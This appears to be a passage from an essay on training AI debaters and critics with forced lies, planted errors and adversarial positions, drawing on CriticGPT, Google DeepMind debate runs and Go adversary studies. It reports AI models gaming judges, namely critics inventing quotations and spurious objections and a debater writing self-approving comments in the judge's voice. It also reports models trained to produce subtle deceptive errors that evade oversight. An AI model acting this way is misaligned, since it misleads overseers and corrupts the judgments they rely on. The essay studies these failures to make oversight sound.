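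A planted error doesn't always make the answer false. If a conclusion needs only three of its four sub-claims, changing one leaves it true. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether each error mattered. One model, the "sneaky generator", rewrote a correct step in a mathematics solution. Another model then tried several times to finish the solution from the original step and from the altered one. The researchers kept the altered step only if this solver succeeded at least 75 percent of the time from the original and never from the altered version. The test doesn't require a human labeller, but it discards errors that the solver can recover from, and it may keep an altered step that is true but doesn't help the solver reach the answer.

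*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a version in which one model plays both parts. The model corrupts a short stretch of its own reasoning on a problem it reliably solves, then tries to reach the right answer from there.

Knowing where the error is also protects against wins for the wrong reason. If Bob beats a lie by inventing a flaw, the judge gives him the same reward as for finding the real one, but a trainer who knows where the error was planted can tell the difference. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that studies of debate and similar methods have mostly measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and far less often whether they identify the real problem.

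### Forced lies replace voluntary ones

Forced lies give Bob practice and can also give him a reason to challenge. If he can't tell lies from honest answers, though, a small number of forced lies gives him no extra reason to do so.

Suppose such a Bob finds the flaw with probability h when he challenges a lie. As before, challenging benefits him only if Alice lies in more than 1/(1 + 7h) of debates, and without forced lies she settles at exactly that rate. The trainer now makes her lie in a share f of debates and lets her choose whether to lie in the rest.

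If f is below 1/(1 + 7h), Alice won't always be honest when she is free. If she were, Bob would meet too few lies to make challenging worthwhile and would stop, and a lie would then earn her 0.9 instead of 0.8. Nor will she push the total above the threshold, because Bob would then challenge every answer, and a lie would earn her 0.9 − 0.7h while honesty earned 0.9. The total therefore stays where it was, and her voluntary lies make up a share of all debates equal to

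v = 1/(1 + 7h) − f.

If f is above the threshold, the forced lies alone make it worthwhile for Bob to challenge every answer. Alice then does better by being honest whenever she has a choice. In the table, h = 1, meaning that every challenge to a lie finds the flaw.

| Forced lies | Voluntary lies | All lies | Bob's challenge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
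| 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 0% | 15% | 100% |

A trainer who introduced forced lies at a rate of 5 percent would see no change in the number of false answers or challenges, because each forced lie would replace a voluntary one.

At h = 1/64, the threshold is 90 percent, so forced lies would leave Alice free in only one debate out of ten. Their main value in that case is that Bob learns from them. As he gets better at finding flaws, the threshold falls towards 12.5 percent, and if he learns to recognise lies, any positive rate is enough to make him challenge them.

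The calculation assumes that forced lies look just like voluntary ones. Suppose that h = 1 and the trainer forces lies in 20 percent of debates, but Bob can recognize half of them as forced. He challenges all of those. Forced lies then occur in only 11.1 percent of the remaining 90 percent of debates, which is below the threshold of 12.5 percent. Alice therefore lies voluntarily in 1.25 percent of all debates, even though the overall rate of forced lies is above the threshold.

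The trainer also has to keep forcing lies as long as both players are learning, because voluntary lies come back if the forced ones stop while training continues.

### Uneven lies leave a blind spot

In the earlier game with the hidden flaw, Bob knows that an answer is false but not whether the error is on the left or the right. Suppose the trainer plants errors on the left in 1.0 percent of debates and on the right in 0.1 percent. If there are no other lies, Bob's best strategy is to challenge the left every time. He finds the error in 10 out of 11 cases, so his record looks excellent.

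But errors on the right now go unchallenged, so Alice starts to lie there voluntarily. As before, her voluntary lies increase until errors are equally common on both sides and Bob challenges the right one time in seven. Alice then lies in 2.0 percent of debates, and nearly half of those lies (0.9 percent of debates) are voluntary.

Planting more errors can make this worse. If the trainer doubles the rate on the left to 2.0 percent and leaves the right unchanged, voluntary lies on the right rise to 1.9 percent. But if the trainer splits the original 1.1 percent evenly, 0.55 percent on each side, the voluntary lies disappear. Any extra lie on one side would make errors more common there, and Bob would direct his challenges to that side.

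Bob can keep Alice honest by spreading his challenges evenly only if there are at most seven places an error could be. He has to challenge each one at least one time in seven, and he gets one challenge per debate. If there were ten and he challenged them equally often, a lie would earn Alice 0.83. With more than seven, Bob has to learn to see where the error is, and labelled errors are the most direct way to teach him.

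### Critics trained on inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) encountered a blind spot of this kind in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which describes how they trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that writes comments on errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from a reward model trained on those rankings.

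The inserted bugs clearly helped, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected that this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better without a known bug to refer to. They also noted that many unaltered answers contain no serious error, so a critic learns less from them, which is the same problem Bob has with an honest Alice.

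CriticGPT's skill carried over to code with naturally occurring errors, where contractors preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63 percent of comparisons. But the version trained by reinforcement learning alone improved less on natural bugs than on inserted ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Nobody in that experiment was trying to exploit this gap, but in debate training Alice would have a reason to tell the kinds of lies that a critic had learned not to mention.

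The researchers reduced the problem with a search procedure that forced the critic to choose more passages of the code and comment on them, much as a forced zoom-in would. This improved its performance on both kinds of bug, but critiques that covered more points also tended to contain more trivial or imaginary ones.

The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from unaltered code, to check for telltale signs of editing. Small models did this poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. Stronger models might be detecting signs of editing, or they might only be better at detecting bugs. Among the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. A model may therefore be able to identify a flaw even when it misjudges the answer overall, so a trainer should test Bob on both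 finding flaws and judging answers.

### Debaters assigned the wrong side

The early experiments with assigned sides tested whether training models to debate helps a judge at all. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 on reading-comprehension questions about passages that the judge couldn't see. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The same model argued for both, so it defended the wrong answer half the time. It could quote from the passage, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Its reward was the judge's score for the answer it defended minus the score for the other answer. The judge learned from the answer key at the same time.

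Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent. A judge trained without arguments stayed at about 67 percent. The experiment showed that a judge could learn from arguments when half of them supported false answers. But neither debater saw what the other had written, so Bob got no practice in challenging Alice.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same kind of question and let the debaters reply to each other. The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on earlier debates. They trained the debater model without an answer key. At each turn, they sampled two speeches for the same side and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

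By the end of training, the model won 67 percent of debates against other versions of itself, up from 31 percent at the start. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with untrained ones. When the researchers instead trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

However, the debaters showed little sign of having learned to expose lies. The judge was right 77 percent of the time after a debate, and 75 percent of the time after reading two cases written independently of each other. It did just as well on one-round debates, in which neither side could reply. The trained debaters used almost twice as many quoted words as the untrained ones. A relevant quotation may be more useful than a rebuttal to a judge who can't see the story, so the game gave Bob little reason to learn to challenge.

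If Alice is assigned the wrong answer half the time, she lies often enough to keep even a blind Bob challenging, provided that more than one challenge in seven finds the flaw. But because she never chooses her own answer in these debates, the trainer can't use them to reward her for choosing honesty, and has to mix them with debates in which she is free to choose.

### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops the assigned sides. Alice argues for an answer she produced, and Bob either agrees or disagrees with it. Bob's choice is close to the one in the running example between letting an answer stand and challenging it. The paper compares debate with "open consultancy", in which Alice defends her own answer without Bob. In earlier comparisons, the lone advocate sometimes had to defend an answer it would not have chosen,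 which could make debate look better than it was.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a program could check. In each of five pairings, a weaker model judged a stronger model that played both Alice and Bob. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

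| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

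The gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better without Bob. Using a stronger judge also reduced the gain, to 3.3 points.

Debate helped when Bob was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what he said. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a significant gain. The judge had done its own checking in 61 to 82 percent of sampled correct verdicts from those pairings when Bob was absent, but in only 16 to 53 percent when he was present. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

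Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and the error rate fell by 7 to 10 points. Bob's opening statement produced all of the gain, and further rounds added nothing. Bob mostly erred by agreeing with wrong answers rather than by inventing flaws in right ones. If Bob is free to choose, he may therefore challenge too little even before honest play gives him a reason to stop.

The study tested the models without training them to debate, and the debaters failed on 26 to 40 percent of the tasks when working alone. The results therefore can't show whether Bob would keep disagreeing in the right places if Alice were almost always correct. A trainer could test this by combining the two approaches, planting errors in Alice's answers while leaving Bob free to agree or disagree. The share of planted errors he disputes directly estimates c, the challenge rate, which can't be inferred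 from his ordinary rewards when Alice is honest.

### Do forced lies teach lying?

Rewarding a model for lying well is likely to make it a better liar. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the same model produced both the helpful and the sneaky solutions. During training, the errors in the sneaky solutions became subtler, and people became worse at spotting them.

One reply is that the model can learn to lie only when it is assigned the sneaky role. Its helpful solutions became more accurate during the same training, and people found them easier to judge correctly. This is encouraging, but the prompt always stated the role, and school mathematics gives a model little reason to confuse the helpful and sneaky roles. After training, a more capable model might infer from some situation that it should play the sneaky role.

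The trainer could also avoid rewarding the decision to lie, using the correction for forced moves described earlier, but would still have to decide whether to reward Alice for defending the lie well. If the trainer doesn't, she remains a poor liar and Bob gets easy practice. If the trainer rewards her simply for winning, she may stop lying. When Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers but rewarded her for convincing the judge, she learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems correctly. This result is encouraging about the incentives in debate, but it means that prompted lies can disappear during training. Kirchner and colleagues prevented this by giving any solution that matched the assigned role a higher reward than any that didn't.

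It is safer to have someone other than Alice do the lying, because Alice then gets no reward for deception. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used separate copies of a model for the sneaky generator and the critic, and McAleese and colleagues had people insert the bugs. In a single round of criticism, the liar only has to write the error. In a recursive debate, the liar also has to take Alice's place for the rest of the argument and defend the false claim at every level, which is harder for a person than inserting a bug.

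### Are they the lies Alice would tell?

Using a separate liar increases the risk that Bob will learn to catch lies unlike the ones Alice would tell. Suppose he exposes 90 percent of planted errors but only 10 percent of the lies Alice would choose. In the running example, lying benefits her whenever he exposes fewer than one in seven of her lies, so he would not deter her despite his high score on planted errors.

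The evidence on whether skill carries over is mixed. CriticGPT did well on natural bugs in ordinary code. But an early critic gave contractors no significant help when McAleese and colleagues asked them to pick the working program from pairs of solutions to hard competition problems. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, and the critics couldn't spot the errors in the failing ones.

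Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested their critic on long solutions written by reasoning models, in which people had labelled the errors. Adversarial training raised its average accuracy on correct and erroneous steps from 54.9 to 60.5 percent, but only because the critic accepted more of the correct steps. The share of erroneous steps it caught, which matters more for deterrence, fell from 64.0 to 52.8 percent.

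Training the liar against Bob should make its lies more realistic, or at least harder to detect. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) compares wrong mathematics solutions from three versions of a small model. The errors were easiest for five other models to correct when the liar had trained without an opponent, harder when it had trained against a model that rated its answers, and hardest when it had trained against one that diagnosed its errors.

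However, the two players need to be well matched. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that one round of training raised the critic's accuracy on human-labelled errors from 70.8 to 76.8 percent. The updated generator then fooled the updated critic only 13.2 percent of the time, and further training on data from that pairing lowered the critic's accuracy to 72.0 percent. The researchers suspected that the mismatch had led to overfitting. When they instead paired the updated generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 percent of the time, the resulting critic reached 77.7 percent.

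The liar's errors would probably be most like Alice's if the liar were a recent copy of her. McAleese and colleagues similarly suggested training models to insert errors like those that models naturally make. The trainer should also record Bob's success rate for each type of error and plant more of the types he misses. In the example with the left and right sub-claims, Bob succeeds 91 percent of the time overall but catches no errors on the right. But the trainer can monitor only the types of error they have listed. The sneaky generator in *SPC* chose from five predefined types, and Alice would have no reason to limit herself to those.

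## Training from the middle of a debate

A forced lie takes the debate to a position that honest play would not reach. The trainer can save that position, or one from any other source, and start debates from it as often as Bob needs practice.

### How to train on one position

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a position and fix all the messages before it. These messages are the prefix.
2. Sample several continuations, and play each one to the end of the debate.
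3. Have the judge decide each continuation, and compare its reward with the group's average.
4. Make the better continuations more likely and the worse ones less likely, but leave the prefix out of the update.

Suppose that in the running example the prefix ends with a lie and the trainer samples eight replies. Bob challenges the lie in two of them, which earn 0.8 on average, and lets it stand in the other six, which earn 0.1 on average. The average for the whole group is 0.275, so challenging scores 0.525 above it and not challenging scores 0.175 below. All eight replies answer the same lie, so the difference can't come from an easier question or a more obvious lie.

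In ordinary training, Bob's incentive to challenge lies is 0.0007 if Alice lies once in a thousand debates. If the trainer starts a tenth of Bob's practice debates from stored lies, the incentive rises to about 0.07 and stays there even if Alice stops lying.

Leaving the prefix out of the update also means that Alice is neither rewarded nor penalized for a lie she didn't choose. And it keeps the lie in place, whereas the lies that Kenton and colleagues prompted disappeared during training.

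*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a language-model version of the technique, called PrefixRL. The model is given the opening part of a correct solution that it would have been very unlikely to write itself, and continues from there. Training on the prefix can be unstable because the text is so unfamiliar to the model, so PrefixRL updates the model only on its continuation. This training also improved the model's success on the original problems without a prefix. The prefixes contained sound reasoning and helped the model past difficult openings, so the result is evidence that training from a supplied prefix works, but not that Bob would learn to catch lies.

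Starting after a lie doesn't guarantee that Bob will challenge it. If he challenges 10 percent of lies, 57 percent of groups of eight contain both a challenge and a silence to compare. If he challenges 1 percent, only 8 percent of groups do. The trainer can include a forced zoom-in in the prefix, but the update then covers only what Bob does after it, not his decision to challenge. The trainer therefore needs some branches that start at that decision, with a minimum probability of challenging, and others that start further down the debate tree.

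The deeper branches are useful because the trainer can teach the levels in reverse order. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which game programs first practised late positions and then gradually moved back towards the start. In the earlier tree, with four sub-claims per claim, three levels and a single false leaf, a random Bob finds the false leaf one time in 64. If he starts at the claim directly above that leaf, he finds it one time in four. Once he chooses correctly there 90 percent of the time, the trainer can start him one level higher, where he wins 22 percent of the time even with a random first choice. Once he chooses correctly 90 percent of the time there too, he wins about 20 percent of the time from the root, so he never has to learn from a success rate of 1 in 64.

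Some debates still have to start at the beginning. Otherwise, Alice's choice between honesty and lying would always be part of the prefix, and she would never be trained on it.

### Where the positions come from

The easiest prefixes to collect come from current play. The trainer runs a debate with the latest model, stops at some turn and samples several continuations. This gives Bob several attempts at answering each lie, but doesn't make Alice lie more often. If Alice lies once in a thousand debates, a thousand prefixes with eight continuations each give Bob eight replies to a single lie and 7,992 to honest answers. His average incentive to challenge is still 0.0007. Branching from current play makes the comparison between replies more precise, but doesn't reach off-path positions.

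Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Self-Debate* how a supply of disagreements can run out. They used a cooperative form of debate, in which a model answered a mathematics problem after reading two of its own earlier solutions and was rewarded according to an answer key. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and in one version the researchers paired its most common answer with its second most common. They discarded problems on which all eight solutions were right or all were wrong. A model that had become right every time would have produced no disagreements to practise on.

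Old checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training, supply lies that Alice no longer tells. Bob once learned to expose many of these lies, so seeing them again helps keep him from forgetting how, but it can't prepare him for a lie that no version of Alice has told.

Forced lies add positions outside that history, but only of kinds the trainer has thought of. Adversarial search looks for positions where Bob fails. The trainer freezes Bob, trains a separate liar to beat him, stores the lies that succeed, and then trains Bob from those positions.

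| Source of positions | Does it reach lies that Alice no longer tells? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Current play | No | Lies disappear as Alice improves |
| Old checkpoints | Yes, if an earlier Alice told them | No new kinds of lie |
| Forced lies | Yes | Limited to the trainer's methods and list of errors |
| Adversarial search | Yes, including lies no one has told before | Finds only what the search is strong enough to find |

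### Which positions are worth practising

Not every off-path position is useful for training. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) compared two sources of training positions for ReBeL, a poker program. ReBeL solves a part of the game a few moves deep, records what each hand is worth there, samples a position at the edge of that part, and repeats from there until the game ends. In a shortened form of Texas hold'em, a network trained this way helped ReBeL play about as well as a standard solver run for 125 rounds on the full game. A network trained on randomly generated positions learned nothing valuable. Brown and colleagues compare training on random positions to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random, since most of the resulting positions would never matter in play.

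Random falsehoods would probably teach Bob just as little. If an answer has nothing to do with the question, the judge can reject it without help, and an Alice who wanted to win wouldn't give it.

ReBeL reaches unusual but relevant positions by having one player at a time move randomly, with probability ε, while the other follows the computed strategy. Brown and colleagues note that the method would still be correct if both players moved randomly, but less efficient, because positions that arise only when both depart from their strategies don't affect equilibrium play. In debate, this suggests letting Alice lie while Bob answers as well as he can. ReBeL's designers limited bets to at most nine options, and its search considers all the remaining moves in each part of the game, so it can find a good reply that the program has never made. Bob, however, learns only from replies he samples, so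 at first he may need forced challenges as well.

ReBeL also shows that a position can be incomplete without probabilities. In poker, the right reply to a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs, so each starting point in ReBeL includes the public moves and the probability of every hidden hand. The same applies to debate when Bob can't tell whether an answer is false. Even if every challenge to a lie finds the flaw, he benefits from challenging only when more than 12.5 percent of the answers are lies, the threshold given earlier. If 5 percent of the stored prefixes contain lies, he will learn never to challenge, and if 50 percent do, he will learn to challenge every answer. The trainer has to choose this proportion deliberately and include honest answers that look like the false ones.

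Brown and colleagues proved that, for any position that could arise in play, the error in ReBeL's estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of search steps. The proof assumes a perfect memory in place of a neural network. The trained program beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit hold'em, over 7,500 hands.

### Returning to mistakes

Experiments with board games measure the effect of starting positions more directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, learned by playing itself, always from the opening position. Trudeau and Bowling's variant, Go-Exploit, starts many of its games from an archive of earlier positions. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) reports that Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9×9 Go.

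In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, that advantage faded as training went on. Go-Exploit picks from its archive uniformly, and they suspected that this works well only while the program has a lot to learn. Once mistakes are rare, most stored positions have nothing left to teach. Their own method favours positions that the program misjudged. If a game ended at move T with result z, the regret of the position at move t is

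R(t) = (1/(T − t)) Σ (V_i − z)²,

where V_i is the program's estimate of the result at move i, and the sum runs from t to T. In the main experiments, half of all games started from one of 100 stored positions with high regret. Some of these came from lines of play that the program had considered but not chosen, so a second network had to estimate their regret.

Tsai and colleagues then continued training a strong 9×9 Go program that already won 69.3 percent of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. After 40 more rounds, its win rate was 70.2 percent with ordinary AlphaZero training and 69.2 percent with Go-Exploit, neither a meaningful change. It rose to 78.2 percent with training from high-regret positions.

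Debate runs into trouble at this stage, when mistakes have become rare and the debaters learn little from average practice. A debate trainer could sample many answers from Alice, including ones she seldom gives, and store those whose outcome Bob predicted badly. But a debate's result depends on a fallible judge, whereas the winner in Go is determined by the rules. High regret might mean that Bob missed a flaw, or only that the judge was erratic, and the archive could fill up with debates decided almost at random. Planted errors help because the trainer knows what the verdict should have been.

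### The positions that beat Go programs

A program that has learned to correct the mistakes it encounters in training can still fail badly in positions that never came up there. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to be much stronger than any human. It played Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99 percent until just before the capture.

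Self-play had not trained KataGo to handle these rings, because both sides played alike and neither steered the game towards them. Similarly, a Bob who has practised only against the current Alice may have an excellent record and still lose to a strange lie.

KataGo's developers responded by training from the middle of the game. From December 2022, they started 0.08 percent of self-play games, about one in 1,250, from positions in which the attack was under way. They later added more positions and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved networks. In the table, "search" is the number of search steps KataGo took before each move.

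| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before defensive training | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |

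A very small share of games was enough to stop the original adversary, which is encouraging for teaching Bob from rare positions. But the training taught only a narrow defense. The retrained adversaries still used rings, just of different shapes or sizes, and a human player can handle all of these variations easily.

Tseng and colleagues also repeated the adversarial search over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 percent of its games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games from every round. Keeping old positions therefore seems to have prevented forgetting, as a debate trainer would hope, but it didn't prevent new failures. The last adversary won 42 percent of games even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search.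 A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5 percent of KataGo's training compute, won 81 percent at 512 steps but only 4 percent at 4,096.

The researchers tested whether KataGo's type of neural network was to blame by training a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer. A retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games. They now consider self-play a likely cause, because training gives a program little incentive to explore when its only opponent is equally strong and plays the same way.

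For debate, these results favour searching adversarially for new lies rather than using a fixed stock, but also show that the search may have to continue for a long time. The trainer should test Bob against a liar trained after his last update, since beating earlier liars is weak evidence that he will beat the next one.

### Branching in debate training

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used branching in debate itself. Their debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The debater started slightly below that level but soon rose above it.

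For each training problem, a program picked one turn of the debate at random. The current model played once up to that turn and then wrote several versions of it. Each version led to a verdict, and only the chosen turn counted in the update. In the two-turn debates, about half of the training was therefore on Alice's solutions and the other half on Bob's critiques of solutions already written.

The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice alone. In one, the judge rewarded her without hearing from Bob. In the other, her rewards came from an answer key, which shows roughly how well a perfect judge would have worked.

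| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only two percentage points, based on three runs without Bob and four with him. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. More important than the gain, this correlation fell steadily after the peak in training without Bob but held up for much longer with him, as did Alice's accuracy.

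Judging from the transcripts, this may be because Alice began to approve her own work when she trained alone, adding comments to her solutions in the voice of the judge or of Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. She did not develop this habit when Bob was in the game, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

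Debate also helped a weaker judge, which the researchers created by stopping the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge was more reliable with two-turn debate than with no debate, and a third turn, in which Alice replied to Bob, helped further. With three turns, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with the standard judge and two turns. In preliminary tests, the third turn did not help the standard judge.

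None of these comparisons shows how much the branching contributed, because there was no otherwise identical run without it. The prefixes came from the current model, so if Alice had stopped making a certain kind of error, Bob would have stopped practising against it.

### When Bob wins by fooling the judge

Bob earned the same reward for attacking an answer whether he exposed a real error or invented one. In early experiments with no length limit on his critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in their post about the work. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her better and worse solutions earn nearly the same reward, so she can learn little from them.

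Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, and Alice's accuracy followed a similar course at all three limits. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. He bluffed against the weakened judge by inventing quotations or claiming that Alice had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless restrained. A word limit restrains the critic but also leaves less room to explain a subtle error.

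In their post, the team compares Bob to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so they accept that Bob may lie if his pressure makes her answers better. That is reasonable if the goal is accurate answers, as long as the judge can still tell good objections from bad ones. It gives less assurance that Alice will be deterred from lying, because deterrence requires a lie to fare worse than the truth when Bob attacks both.

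Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems. The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections, so the judge became less reliable during training. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the judge became more reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the judge improved in one and got worse in the other.

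### Bob's skill when errors become rare

The Google DeepMind runs never left Bob with almost nothing to catch, but they do show what limits him before that point.

A stable win rate can hide progress, because both players may be improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, and each Bob with different versions of Alice. Bob improved during roughly the first quarter of the run and Alice during the first 40 percent. Neither improved consistently after those points. The researchers saw no clear cycles, and so no sign of the relapse into lying that Irving and colleagues had feared. But Bob stopped improving while he still had plenty of errors to learn from, so a shortage of lies can't explain his plateau.

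A further experiment tested whether Bob could do better. The researchers froze Alice and gave Bob rewards based on the answer key. He learned reasonably well to say whether her answer was right when rewarded for that, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give him a clear signal, or too reluctant to change its mind. The second task also required him to defend correct answers, which he never has to do in ordinary debate. Still, the contrast suggests that recognising an error is easier for Bob than convincing the judge of it. The hit rate h depends on both, so Bob may still fail to deter Alice even when he knows she is wrong. Practice from stored lies would make him more persuasive only if the judge's verdicts were good enough to learn from.

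The reward design also affects Bob's willingness to challenge. In the running example, an honest Alice teaches him to keep quiet. In the Google DeepMind runs, he had to comment on every answer and got more reward when the judge turned against it. He often conceded early in training but rarely later, even though one of his prompts told him to confirm correct solutions. This Bob is unlikely to stop objecting when Alice becomes honest, but he could lose the ability to make true objections.

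Suppose all the critic's prefixes come from current play. He practises on one wrong answer for every three correct ones when Alice is right 75 percent of the time, but only one for every 99 correct ones when she is right 99 percent of the time. Nearly all his rewards then depend on how well he can make a correct answer look wrong. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model could solve most of the problems from the start. The spurious objections in that experiment fit this prediction, although they may have had other causes.

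Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's training matters. In preliminary runs where Bob, the critic, didn't learn, results were no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. That comparison tests the effect of his learning, but not of forced exploration. They came closest to forcing lies when they prompted for wrong answers, but the effect of the prompts didn't last. Neither they nor Wells and colleagues compared a Bob who practised on positions outside current play with one who didn't.

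That test could follow the comparison by Tsai and colleagues, in which only the starting positions differed. A trainer would choose problems that Alice almost always solves and train two copies of Bob. One would practise only on her current answers. The other would do the same amount of training but start a tenth of it from stored lies. The trainer would then train a new liar against each copy and count how many lies that copy exposed. Testing the copies on the stored lies would not be enough, since KataGo also looked safe until someone retrained the adversary.

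## Flaws nobody can find, and remedies without forced errors

More practice helps Bob only with flaws he could learn to find. Alice can sometimes build a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, although both know it exists. These obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes drew attention to in 2020, limit what forced challenges can achieve.

### The hidden factor

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes chosen at random. The Miller-Rabin test quickly shows that x isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, and RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

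Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into q ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these sub-claims is false. Bob knows this because he can run a primality test, but he would have to factor x to choose the right range every time. Alice divides the range he picks and makes the same claim about each part. At the bottom of the tree, the judge only has to divide x by a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor.

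If x has 2,048 binary digits and Alice splits each range in half, Bob has to choose between two halves about a thousand times. If he guesses, his hit rate h is about 2^−1000. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, but she doesn't need to, because splitting a range takes no skill.

In this example, Bob could show the judge the result of the test. In other cases, his knowledge may come from long experience that he can't turn into a short argument. He can then say only that one of Alice's steps must be wrong, which a dishonest Bob could also say about a sound argument. Writing out the full argument is often impossible too. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach its answer by a short computation but be unable to produce the far longer version that a person could check.

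### Why more practice doesn't raise the hit rate

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random. Every zoom-in therefore has the same expected reward. In the policy-gradient formula given earlier, the contributions of the different zoom-ins cancel out, because raising the probability of one means lowering the others. The expected gradient at that position is therefore zero, and it stays zero even if training visits the position a thousand times as often.

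Planted errors don't help either. A trainer who makes x by multiplying two primes knows where the flaw is and can label the right choice at every level. Bob could memorise the factors of that x, but they wouldn't help him with the next x, which has different factors.

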